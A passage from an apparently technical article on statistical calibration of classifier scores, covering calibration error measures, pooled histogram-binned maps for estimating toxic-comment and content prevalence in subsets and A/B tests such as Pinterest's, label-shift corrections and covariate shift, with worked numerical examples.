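Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, avoid test bins altogether. They sort the items by score and add up the differences between label and score:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (label − score), summed over the k lowest-scoring items.

On a plot of C_k against k/n, the slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration there, so a calibrated classifier gives a nearly flat line. One summary is the range of C, which is its highest value minus its lowest, including the starting value of zero. For the raw comment scores, C falls from 0 to −0.17, so the range is 0.17. If the scores were calibrated, noise alone would give a range of about 0.02.

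Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues emphasise that there is nothing to tune, so an analyst cannot improve the result by choosing convenient bins. This matters if a regulator sets a limit on calibration error.

The range, however, equals the largest total error over any single stretch of scores, not the average error. Suppose predictions are 0.10 too low for the lower-scoring half of the items and 0.10 too high for the other half. The ECE is 0.10, but C rises to 0.05 and returns to zero, so the range is only 0.05. Ciosek and colleagues consider cumulative measures good for detecting miscalibration but hard to interpret as amounts of it.

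### Measures that are useful for decisions

A site mainly wants to know whether it can act on its probabilities. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions, and testable if a site can estimate it reliably from a finite sample.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that a calibration measure can be testable without being actionable. Suppose 75% of comments are toxic, and a classifier gives 0.74 to every toxic comment and 0.76 to every harmless one. Moving each prediction by 0.01 would make them all 0.75, which is calibrated. The distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change that makes the predictions calibrated, is therefore at most 0.01. But a site that removes comments at 0.75 and above would remove all the harmless comments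 and keep all the toxic ones. The ECE does reveal the problem, since it is 0.385. The paper also shows that adjusting the predictions afterwards can limit the decision loss to the order of the square root of the distance, and that no adjustment can guarantee a better rate.

ECE is actionable but not testable for continuous scores. Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, the largest total error over any range of predictions. The range of C described above estimates it from a sample. They prove that, for a site that acts above some threshold, no adjustment that keeps the order of the predictions could reduce the expected loss by more than twice this error. Their bound on the sampling error is very loose for small samples. At 90% confidence, it is 0.70 with 1,000 labels, and reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 200,000.

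Rossellini and colleagues defend considering only adjustments that keep the order of the scores, arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that this restriction misses some kinds of miscalibration, and they want a guarantee against every possible adjustment.

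They first prove that no testable measure can give this guarantee to someone who acts on the exact predictions. If calibrated predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, they are all different in any finite sample, so with hindsight one could replace each prediction with its label, which lowers the squared error by at least 1/9. An actionable measure must therefore be at least 1/9 on every sample, while a testable one must approach zero as the sample grows. Gopalan and colleagues show that decision loss remains hard to estimate even if the allowed adjustments change only gradually with the prediction.

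Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the impossibility by having the user round each prediction before acting on it. Binned ECE is then both actionable and testable, and its estimation error falls as n^(−1/3) if the number of bins grows as n^(1/3). Their own measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds predictions randomly to a grid and balances the grid spacing against the measured loss. Its estimation error falls almost as fast as n^(−1/2), which is close to the best possible rate. In most of their experimental settings, its estimates varied less than those of other measures.

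The choice of measure can change which correction looks best. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) compared five corrections of an ImageNet classifier. One had the lowest squared error, another had the lowest class-wise calibration error, and a third had the lowest error for the chosen category and for a set of user goals.

### Which measure suits a binned map

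Most of these difficulties come from continuous scores and do not affect histogram binning. If the site uses the map's bins for the test, every item in a test bin has the same prediction, so errors within a bin cannot cancel. The map has already rounded the predictions, as Bairaktari and colleagues require. Rossellini and colleagues confirm that ECE is testable for predictors with a limited set of outputs.

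Sampling noise is the only remaining source of error in the measurement, so the best single measure for a binned map is the average squared gap minus the sampling variance. The site should publish it with a table of each bin's gap and standard error, since one bad bin can matter more than the average. The squared error of both maps on the same fresh items is better for comparing a binned map with a smooth one, because it needs no test bins and counts lost sharpness as well as miscalibration.

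Testing the map can take more labels than building it. For a bin with a rate of 0.45, measuring the gap to within 0.05 (two standard errors) takes about 400 fresh labels. Five bins would take about 2,000, twice as many as the site used to build the map.

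## Using one map for many subsets

A calibration map can estimate how common a category is among unlabelled items. The news site with the five-bin map could apply it to comments on its sports pages, comments from one week, or comments that one group of readers saw. The site only has to score the comments and count how many fall in each bin.

For a given subset, let c_b be the bin share of bin b, and r_b the share of the subset's comments in that bin that are toxic. Every comment is in exactly one bin, so the subset's prevalence is

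Σ c_b × r_b.

The site gets c_b by counting, but it can't get r_b without labels from the subset. It therefore uses p̂_b, the bin rate from the pooled map:

estimated prevalence = Σ c_b × p̂_b.

This assumes that the subset has the same bin rates as the calibration set, which may be false if its comments differ from others with the same scores (see the next section). For a subset with mostly low scores, the calculation is:

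| Score | Bin share | Pooled bin rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.054 |
| 0.85 and above | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.060 |

The products add up to 0.172, so the estimated prevalence is 17.2%, compared with 30% in the calibration set.

Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that such an estimate always lies between the lowest and highest bin rates. With this map, even a subset with no toxic comments would get an estimate of at least 2%.

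Wu and Resnick used the method to track toxic comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube through 2022. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Wu and Resnick fitted a curve to Perspective's scores for each platform and applied it to 52 weeks of new comments without collecting more labels. They estimated that 7.75% of the comments were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 12.93% on YouTube. In May 2022 Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. The old curves no longer applied, so they fitted new ones to the new scores of the same labelled comments. The weekly estimates then changed only slightly.

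### The error of one estimate

The bin rates come from different labelled comments, so their sampling errors are independent. If the bin shares are exact, the variance of the estimate is

Σ c_b² × Var(p̂_b), with Var(p̂_b) = p̂_b(1 − p̂_b) / N_b.

Each bin of the map has 200 labels. The five terms of the variance are 1.57, 2.30, 1.80, 1.78 and 0.60 hundred-thousandths, which add up to 0.0000805. The square root is 0.009, so the estimate of 17.2% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

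Scoring more comments doesn't reduce this error, because it comes entirely from the 1,000 labels. If the subset is itself a sample, the bin shares add a second error. For example, if the site scores 10,000 comments to represent a whole year, the shares add a standard error of 0.2 points. The total is still about 0.9 points, because variances add and the map's variance is much larger. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same pattern for a related correction, whose confidence interval has a length that depends only on the number of calibration labels when test data is unlimited.

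Ignoring the map's error can make confidence intervals far too narrow. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a cheap language model to score other models' answers and a more expensive one to label some of those answers. They fitted one calibration map and reused it for several models. When they treated the map as exact, their 95% intervals contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the map on resampled labels, along with a correction for bias, raised coverage to about 95%.

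### Differences between subsets

Suppose the site tests a new comment form. Comments written with the old form have the bin shares in the table above, and those written with the new form have shares of 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.07. The map gives 16.0% for the new form, 1.2 points lower than for the old one. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points. If these errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and the site couldn't tell whether the new form had any effect.

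The errors are not independent, because both estimates use the same bin rates. If the true rate in the fourth bin is 0.41 instead of 0.45, the estimate is 0.48 points too high for the old form and 0.44 points too high for the new one. The difference is wrong by only 0.04 points. Writing c_b and c′_b for the two sets of bin shares, the variance of the difference is

Σ (c_b − c′_b)² × Var(p̂_b).

This gives a standard error of 0.05 points. With 100,000 independent comments for each form, sampling error in the bin shares contributes 0.1 points, which brings the combined standard error to 0.11. The difference of 1.2 points is about ten times its standard error, even though neither prevalence is known to within a point.

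The gain depends on how similar the bin shares are. If two subsets have no bins in common, there is no gain, because no errors cancel. If their bin shares are identical, the estimated difference is exactly zero with a standard error of zero, even if one subset has more toxic comments at every score. The formula covers only sampling error in the pooled bin rates, so it would not reveal this problem.

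Labelling mistakes can partly cancel too. Suppose the labeller catches a fraction a of the toxic comments and wrongly marks a fraction f of the harmless ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, note that a true prevalence of θ then appears as

aθ + f(1 − θ).

The second term matters most for rare categories. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.001, a true prevalence of 0.10% appears as 0.19%, and about half of the apparent positives are false. A true prevalence of 0.08% appears as 0.17%. Both levels are about twice what they should be, but the difference between them is 0.018 percentage points instead of 0.020, because the apparent difference is (a − f)(θ₁ − θ₂). This formula holds only if the labeller makes mistakes at the same rates in both subsets.

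### Choosing which items to label

When a category is rare, a random sample puts few labels in the high-scoring bins, so a site can choose to label more high-scoring comments. Wu and Resnick explain that this leaves the map unchanged, because choosing more comments from a bin doesn't change the share of them that are positive. But the proportion of positives in the whole labelled sample no longer estimates prevalence. To estimate it, the site has to weight each bin's positive rate by the share of all its comments that fall in that bin.

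The best way to spread the labels depends on what the site wants to estimate. Take the earlier example in which 5% of comments are toxic and ten equal-width bins hold between 720 and 6 of every 1,000 comments. Suppose a filter removes all comments that score 0.7 or more, and comments from the lowest bin take their place. If the bin rates stay the same, the prevalence falls by about 1.4 points. With 1,000 labels, the standard errors in percentage points are:

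| How the site spreads its labels | Prevalence before the filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to comments | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| In proportion to comments times score | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Equally across bins | 0.91 | 0.07 |

(The second row uses the middle of each bin as its score.)

Labeling the same number of comments in each bin works well for measuring the filter's effect, which is mainly on high-scoring comments, but poorly for measuring overall prevalence, because the lowest bin holds 72% of the comments and gets only 100 labels. Sampling in proportion to score makes the estimate of the filter's effect much more precise without making the overall estimate less precise.

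This method needs a correction within each bin. If the chance of choosing a comment is proportional to its score, the labelled comments will have higher scores on average than the bin as a whole, so each should have a weight of 1 divided by its score. The weights hardly differ in the top bin, but in the lowest bin a comment that scores 0.01 counts ten times as much as one that scores 0.10. This makes the lowest bin's rate less precise than its number of labels suggests, so the true figure in the second row would be somewhat higher than 0.59.

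Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly sampling should favour high scores in a simulation with 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them positive. They drew 10,000 items for labelling, with probabilities proportional to the number of views times a power of the score. Using the score itself made the confidence interval for prevalence 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself did, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights then dominated the estimate. A less accurate score widened the intervals by up to 63% but didn't bias the estimates.

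### Pinterest's system

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a pooled map to measure the effects of its product experiments, hundreds of which run at the same time. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each experiment randomly assigns users to groups called arms. The control arm keeps the current product and the treatment arm gets a change. Pinterest wants to know how the change affects the prevalence of categories such as AI-generated images or recipes. It counts impressions, so an image seen a thousand times counts a thousand times.

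A language model produces the labels using instructions that experts have reviewed. Labelling a new sample for every arm would be expensive, and a bulk labelling job takes 10 to 24 hours. Pinterest therefore labels one sample from the whole platform, builds a map for each category, and reuses these maps. For each arm and day, a database query counts the impressions in each bin and multiplies the bin shares by the pooled bin rates.

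About 80% of impressions fall in the lowest of ten equal-width bins, and each bin above 0.3 holds only about 2%. A sample of 10,000 items drawn in proportion to impressions would put at most about 200 in each of those higher bins. Pinterest instead samples in proportion to impressions times score, which puts at least 7% of the labelled items in every bin and about 16% in the top one. In a separate comparison over a year of daily measurements, Dobi and colleagues found that this kind of sampling raised the share of positives among labelled items by a factor of 6 to 11.

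Xu and colleagues chose ten equal-width bins as a simple default and left adaptive bins to future work. They suggest basing the bins on score ranks as one alternative, because item rankings tend to be more stable from day to day than the scores.

### Two tests against fresh labels

Xu and colleagues compared the map with a reference estimate, for which they labelled a new sample from each arm. The first experiment filtered out items from two categories. For the first category, the filter removed items with scores of at least 0.70, and for the second, items with scores of at least 0.10. The estimates, with 95% intervals, were:

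| | Reference, in % | Map, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1, control | 3.61 (3.40 to 3.82) | 3.81 (3.67 to 3.95) |
| Category 1, filtered | 2.91 (2.72 to 3.10) | 2.78 (2.64 to 2.92) |
| Category 1, reduction | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Category 2, control | 1.32 (1.20 to 1.43) | 1.36 (1.20 to 1.52) |
| Category 2, filtered | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) | 0.87 (0.70 to 1.04) |
| Category 2, reduction | 0.31 | 0.49 |

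The map correctly showed that both filters worked, but it overstated the reductions by 47% and 58%. Three of its four estimates lie inside the reference intervals. The fourth, 0.87%, is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%, although Xu and colleagues write that all four lie inside.

The reductions look less accurate than the levels because the errors in the two arms' levels go in opposite directions and add up when one level is subtracted from the other. For the first category, the map was 0.20 points too high for the control arm and 0.13 too low for the filtered arm, so it overstated the reduction by 0.33 points. Chance could explain either overstatement, since each is between one and two and a half standard errors, depending on how much of the map's own error cancels. A real bias is also plausible, because the filter acts on the score itself and the items that replaced the filtered ones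 may have belonged to the category more often than their scores indicated. Pinterest also altered the published numbers for confidentiality, so the exact size of the gap may not mean much.

The second experiment changed the icon of a menu for hiding and reporting content, which should not affect prevalence. The map estimated changes of 0.01 and −0.04 points for the two categories, while the reference estimates changed by about 0.1 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The map's estimates were closer to zero, as expected, because its errors largely cancel while the reference has new sampling errors in each arm. However, this is a fairly easy test, because the map will show almost no change whenever the two arms have almost the same bin shares.

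The published p-values for the map in this experiment are roughly those you would get by treating the two arms' errors as independent. That treatment ignores the cancellation and makes small effects harder to detect. Xu and colleagues describe a simulation that could avoid this problem by drawing one set of plausible bin rates and applying it to both arms. Repeating the draw many times would give an interval for the difference between the arms that accounts for the map's shared error.

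### How to read agreement with fresh labels

The two experiments give eight prevalence estimates to compare, one for each category and arm. The map's 95% interval contained the reference estimate in seven cases and overlapped the reference interval in all eight, but 95% is not the right benchmark for either count.

The reference estimate has its own sampling error, so the map's 95% interval should contain it less than 95% of the time. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that a 95% interval will contain 95% of later estimates as a common mistake. If both estimates are unbiased and equally precise, the interval should contain the reference estimate 83% of the time, or in six to seven cases out of eight, so seven is compatible with an unbiased map.

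Overlap is a much easier test to pass. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports simulations in which two 95% intervals from the same population overlapped about 99.5% of the time. Intervals can also overlap when the two estimates differ significantly, so overlap in all eight cases does little to rule out a moderate bias.

A pooled map can look accurate across many comparisons if most experiments barely change the category's prevalence. Netflix had a similar problem with a different method, which uses 14 days of data to predict the results of experiments at 63 days. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that the method's conclusions were about 95% consistent with the measured long-term results, but that it identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a significant long-term benefit. The most informative tests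 of a pooled map are therefore on arms where the prevalence changed, as in the filtering experiment.

A site can also audit one subset by labelling a few of its items and averaging the difference between label and calibrated probability. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each model they evaluate. Their audit found that the map overestimated quality by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model instructed to give unhelpful answers. Smaller errors are harder to find. For the subset of comments with an estimated prevalence of 17.2%, an audit with 200 labels has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so it would reliably catch only errors well above 4 points.

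### What a sign test on daily differences can show

The third experiment at Pinterest targeted a small part of the first category, so any effect on the whole category would be small. The reference estimates were 3.83% for the control arm and 3.67% for the treatment arm. This difference is not significant. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.31, although their intervals imply about 0.10 if the two samples are independent.

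They then used the map to estimate the difference for each day separately, with the same bin rates throughout. The average was again −0.16 points, or about 4% of the prevalence, and the daily differences were consistently negative. A sign test, which counts the positive and negative days and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided, gave a p-value close to zero. For example, 14 negative days out of 14 would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.0001.

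The sign test can be much more sensitive than comparing the two levels because it leaves out the map's error. Its result therefore applies only to that map. It can show that the treatment arm had a consistently different mix of scores, but not that the bin rates correctly translate this mix into prevalence. Adding more days does not correct a mistake in the map, because the same mistake repeats every day.

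In the five-bin map, suppose a change to the site moves 2% of comments out of the fourth bin, half into the third and half into the fifth. The map gives an effect of

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.75 − 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.0005,

an increase of 0.05 points. If the true rate in the fourth bin is 0.48, which is less than one standard error away, the effect is actually a decrease of 0.01 points. The map would still show an increase every day, and the sign test would find it highly significant. This is less of a concern when a treatment simply moves items from high-scoring bins to low-scoring ones, because the direction is then clear as long as the bin rates rise with the score.

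The test also assumes that the days are independent, but the same users stay in each arm throughout an experiment. If the treatment arm happens to get more users who like recipes, it will probably show more recipes every day, with or without a treatment effect. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, measured the effect of this dependence at YouTube. If the days were independent, running an experiment for 14 days instead of one would make its confidence interval 73% narrower. The actual reduction was 24% for the number of daily active users and 58% for the number of crashes. Their model has a correlation ρ between a user's values on different days, and the width of the interval after T days, relative to the first day, is

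√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T).

The two YouTube results correspond to correlations of about 0.55 and 0.11. If days are independent, an experiment with no effect has a 1.3% chance of giving the same sign on at least 12 of 14 days. If the daily differences are normally distributed, this chance rises to about 8% with a correlation of 0.11 and more than 40% with 0.55. We don't know the correlation for Pinterest's categories, but a p-value close to zero from the sign test probably overstates the evidence.

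Xu and colleagues also give a 95% interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the daily differences. This interval describes how much the difference varies from day to day, and isn't a confidence interval for the average effect.

To check for false alarms, they applied the daily method to the new menu icon experiment and got p-values of about 0.75 and 0.25. One experiment can't establish a false alarm rate. A better check would be to run the test on many experiments in which both arms get the same product, and count how often it gives a significant result.

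## When bin rates change between populations

The prevalence estimate in the previous section assumes that a subset has the same bin rates as the calibration set. If it does not, the estimate is off by

Σ c_b × (p̂_b − r_b).

This is the estimate minus the true prevalence, where c_b is again the bin share, p̂_b the pooled bin rate and r_b the subset's own rate. A gap of 0.10 between p̂_b and r_b adds 4 percentage points to the error in a bin that holds 40% of the subset, but only 0.2 points in a bin that holds 2%.

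The error is zero if the two rates agree in every bin that the subset uses, or if gaps in opposite directions cancel. The rates agree, apart from sampling error, when the score alone decides which items enter the subset. Otherwise, they may differ. Wu and Resnick found that a YouTube comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. Labeling more items from the pooled population does not help, because it brings p̂_b closer to that population's rate rather than the subset's.

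### Two assumptions that conflict

A site without labels from the new population has to assume that something about the old population also holds in the new one. It can assume that comments with the same score have the same chance of being toxic in both populations. The pooled map depends on this assumption, and Pinterest's system depends on it within each category. Alternatively, the site can assume that toxic comments have the same score distribution in both populations, and that harmless comments do too. This holds under label shift, where the prevalence of each label changes but the distribution of features within each label stays the same.

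Bayes' rule shows how the two assumptions conflict. If π is the prevalence, the odds that a comment in bin b is toxic are

r_b / (1 − r_b) = π / (1 − π) × P(b | toxic) / P(b | harmless).

The last fraction compares how often toxic and harmless comments land in the bin. Label shift leaves this fraction unchanged, so a change in prevalence multiplies the odds in every bin by the same number. This changes the bin rates, contradicting the first assumption, except in bins where all comments have the same label and the odds are therefore zero or infinite. When prevalence changes, both assumptions can therefore hold only if the score separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly.

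Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the two assumptions by asking whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A disease causes its symptoms, so patients with the disease should have much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common, which fits label shift. The words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which fits a stable chance of toxicity for given words. Even if that chance is stable, the chance of toxicity at a given score may not be, as explained below.

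### Correcting the map for a new prevalence

Under label shift, a site that knows the new prevalence can correct its map. Suppose prevalence falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The overall odds fall from 3/7 to 1/9, so the odds in every bin have to be multiplied by 7/27, or about 0.26. A bin rate of 0.45 has odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. These become 0.21, and the corrected bin rate is 0.21/1.21, or 0.175. For an old prevalence p, a new prevalence q and a bin rate r, the corrected rate is

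(q/p) r / [(q/p) r + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) (1 − r)].

The table applies this to the whole five-bin map. The bin shares are those that label shift would produce at a prevalence of 0.10.

| Score | Bin share | Pooled rate | Corrected rate | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
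| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| 0.85 and above | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.036 |

The last column adds up to 0.131, so the uncorrected map would give an estimated prevalence of 23.1% when the true prevalence is 10%. This error is more than ten times the sampling error of about one point in the previous section.

The uncorrected map does respond to the fall in prevalence, but too weakly. In the calibration set, toxic comments have an average bin rate of 0.541 and harmless ones 0.197. Label shift leaves these averages unchanged, so at a prevalence of q the map's estimate is

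0.541q + 0.197(1 − q) = 0.197 + 0.345q.

The map therefore reflects only about a third of any change in prevalence. This fraction is the variance of the bin rates divided by p(1 − p), the variance they would have if every bin rate were 0 or 1. It is larger for a sharper map and zero for a constant prediction.

The same effect can be severe for a detector that only flags items or lets them pass. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applies one detector to three datasets and measures its precision, the share of flagged items that are positive. Precision was 1.00 and 0.91 on two datasets where 100% and 82% of the items were positive. On the third, where 10.5% were positive, it was 0.183, about a fifth of the average of the other two. Bayes' rule gives 0.177 for the third dataset, using that dataset's prevalence and the share of its positives that the detector caught. This explains the drop,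 but it could not have been used to predict the drop without labels.

Sun and colleagues tested the correction when labels from the new population are scarce. They simulated a fall in prevalence from 0.5 to 0.1, with 1,000 labels from the old population (the source) and 100 from the new one (the target). The table splits the average squared error into its calibration and sharpness parts:

| Method | Calibration part | Sharpness part | Total |
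|---|---|---|---|
| Source map, unchanged | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| New map from the 100 target labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Correction applied to raw scores | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Source map, then correction | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

The new map was worse than the uncorrected old one. A hundred labels are enough for only four or five bins, so the top bin held at least a fifth of all items. Only a tenth of all items were positive, so the map could not separate the likely positives from the rest. Correcting the raw scores also failed, because they were miscalibrated before the shift. The combined method keeps the ten bins of the source map and uses the target labels only to estimate the new prevalence. Ignoring constants, it needs about 100 target labels to reduce the squared error to 0.01, compared with 1,000 for a new map.

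Label shift held exactly in this simulation, so the result is a best case. A corrected rate is also very uncertain when prevalence is estimated from 100 labels. If the true prevalence is 0.10, estimates within two standard errors of it range from 0.04 to 0.16, and a bin rate of 0.45 would be corrected to anywhere from 0.07 to 0.27.

A single correction is not enough if prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups. In that situation, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) finds that the gap between groups in average prediction error widened under every training method tested.

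### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

Under label shift, the site can estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled comments, most simply by solving the formula above for q. If the pooled map's estimate is 0.231, then q is (0.231 − 0.197)/0.345, or about 0.10. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) reviews this method, called probabilistic adjusted classify and count, and an iterative alternative. The alternative starts from the old prevalence, averages the bin rates over the new comments, treats that average as the new prevalence, corrects the bin rates and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 0.30 to 0.231, then to 0.190, and eventually settles at 0.10.

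Dividing by 0.345 nearly triples any error in the pooled estimate. If label shift is the wrong assumption, the formula can give an impossible prevalence. For the subset in the previous section, it turns an estimate of 17.2% into −7%, which the site would have to set to zero.

The bin shares explain the failure. In that subset, 40% of comments scored below 0.10. In the calibration set, 28% of harmless comments and 1% of toxic ones did. If only the proportion of toxic comments had changed, at most 28% of the subset would have scored that low, so label shift alone cannot have produced it. The site can check this without labeling any new comments.

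Banks often have an estimate of how many current borrowers will default, but they don't know which ones. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that knowing the new prevalence is not enough to determine the corrected probabilities. In an artificial example with 17 credit grades, the default rate rises from 1% to 5% and the mix of grades changes in a way that label shift cannot explain. The label-shift formula gave borrowers an average default probability of 6.0%, even though it used the 5% target as an input. Seven other methods matched the target almost exactly but disagreed about individual borrowers, and the AUROC implied by their probabilities ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The average of a corrected map must therefore match the known prevalence, but a match doesn't show that the map is correct.

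When label shift holds, binned scores work well for estimating prevalence. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, model the counts of positives, negatives and unlabelled items in each bin together, so their intervals include the sampling error from both the labelled and unlabelled datasets. Their simulations supported using eight equal-mass bins. Using 16 or 32 brought no significant gain and sometimes made the intervals too narrow. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every score made the estimates from equal-width bins worse but did not affect those from equal-mass bins, because it does not change the order of the items or which items fall in each equal-mass bin.

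They varied prevalence in most of their test sets by choosing items according to their labels, which is common in this field. Wu and Resnick point out that this sampling keeps the score distributions of positives and negatives fixed. This guarantees that the assumption the methods need is true in the test sets, so good results provide little evidence about how often it is true in practice.

Miscalibration from before a shift can matter more than the shift itself. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, changed the class frequencies in five text datasets and measured the ECE of each model's confidence in its chosen answer. Moderate shifts mostly raised ECE by less than 1.5 points. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it is given, had an average ECE of 0.271 under shift. Correcting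 iteratively for the shift, without labels, reduced this to 0.254. Recalibrating first on labelled data from before the shift and then applying the same correction reduced it to 0.071.

A pooled map can give a biased estimate of prevalence even when ECE increases this little. When toxic comments become rarer, confidence in "toxic" becomes too high and confidence in "not toxic" too low. These errors partly cancel in an ECE that pools both answers, but both raise the estimate of prevalence.

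Iqbal and colleagues also found that the correction has to start from the prevalence implied by the model's own probabilities. On the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, starting from the true class frequencies left every untrained model worse calibrated than it was with no correction. Histogram binning avoids this problem because the average of a binned map over a random calibration sample equals the prevalence in that sample.

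### Testing both assumptions in simulations

Wu and Resnick call their framework Calibrate-Extrapolate. The site first uses labels to estimate how scores and labels go together in a base dataset, and then carries over either the calibration curve or the two score distributions to a target dataset. In their simulations they knew which of the two really stayed the same. Each dataset had 20,000 items, with up to 2,000 labels from the base dataset and none from the target. The table gives prevalence in %:

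| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True base | True target | Estimate from curve | Estimate from score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | strong | 20.0 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| Score distributions | weak | 20.0 | 60.0 | 23.9 | 60.5 |
| Curve | strong | 23.1 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Curve | weak | 31.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 98.0 |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption. Under the wrong assumption, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak classifier by 36 to 65. Reusing the curve under label shift captured about 80% of the rise in prevalence with the strong classifier and 10% with the weak one, as expected from their difference in sharpness. In the last row, prevalence rose by only two points, but the method based on score distributions overestimated it at 98% because it inflated the small change in scores.

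Wu and Resnick applied both methods to their year of social media comments. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was estimated to be more toxic than Reddit assuming a stable calibration curve, but less toxic assuming stable score distributions.

They prefer the stable curve for these data because its estimates barely moved when Perspective's scores dropped in May 2022, while estimates based on the score distributions fell sharply. Real toxicity probably did not change that week. As a general check, they recommend comparing two different classifiers, since an assumption is more plausible if both lead to similar estimates under it.

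However, the check is biased in favour of the stable curve. Reusing a curve pulls every estimate towards the base prevalence, most strongly for weak classifiers. Two useless classifiers would agree perfectly, since both would give the base prevalence every week. Agreement is therefore more convincing if both classifiers are sharp.

### Why bin rates can change when individual items do not

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of items while the chance of the label given an item's features stays the same. A calibration map fitted before such a change is often inaccurate afterward.

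Suppose the fourth bin of the map contains equal numbers of two kinds of comment. Jokes with swear words are toxic 20% of the time and insults in polite language 70% of the time, so the bin rate is 0.45. On the sports pages, four-fifths of the comments in this bin are jokes, so the rate there is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.30. Each kind of comment is still toxic at the same rate and gets the same score from the classifier.

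To see when this happens, let η be the chance that a comment is toxic given its features, and let w be how many times as common such comments are within the bin in the subset as in the calibration population. The bin rate then changes by

average of (w × η) − average of η,

where both averages are over the bin in the calibration population. This is the covariance between w and η. In the example w is 1.6 for jokes and 0.4 for insults, so the change is (1.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.70)/2 − 0.45, or −0.15. The rate stays the same if the comments that become more common are, on average, as toxic as the rest of the bin. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) gives a condition of this kind for a single target population.

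A map that has to work for every possible subset must meet a much stricter condition. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that bin rates stay the same under every change in the mix of existing items only if all the items in each bin have the same chance of label 1. If that chance varies continuously with some feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, no finite number of bins can meet this condition. Narrower bins can separate items with different scores, but jokes and insults with identical scores stay in the same bin however narrow it is.

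Label shift does not have this weakness, as Tasche also notes. If toxic comments keep the same distribution of features, they keep the same distribution of scores under any classifier, and they fall into any set of bins in the same proportions.

A site can correct for covariate shift by weighting its calibration comments. If it counts each joke 1.6 times and each insult 0.4 times, the fourth bin gets the correct rate of 0.30. The weights are usually unknown, but one method that Moreo describes estimates them by training a second classifier to tell the two populations apart. This classifier needs the comments or their features, because a joke and an insult can have the same score. Gupta and colleagues prove that binning keeps its calibration guarantee if the weights are known or can be estimated well. No guarantee is possible if the weights are unknown and can take any form.

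Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier, estimating prevalence and predicting accuracy under shift are equivalent problems, so a perfect solution to one would solve the other two. For example, if a method could estimate prevalence in any set of comments, a site could apply it to each bin to get the bin rates. The site therefore has to choose an assumption whichever of the three problems it tries to solve.

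### Testing whether bin rates are equal

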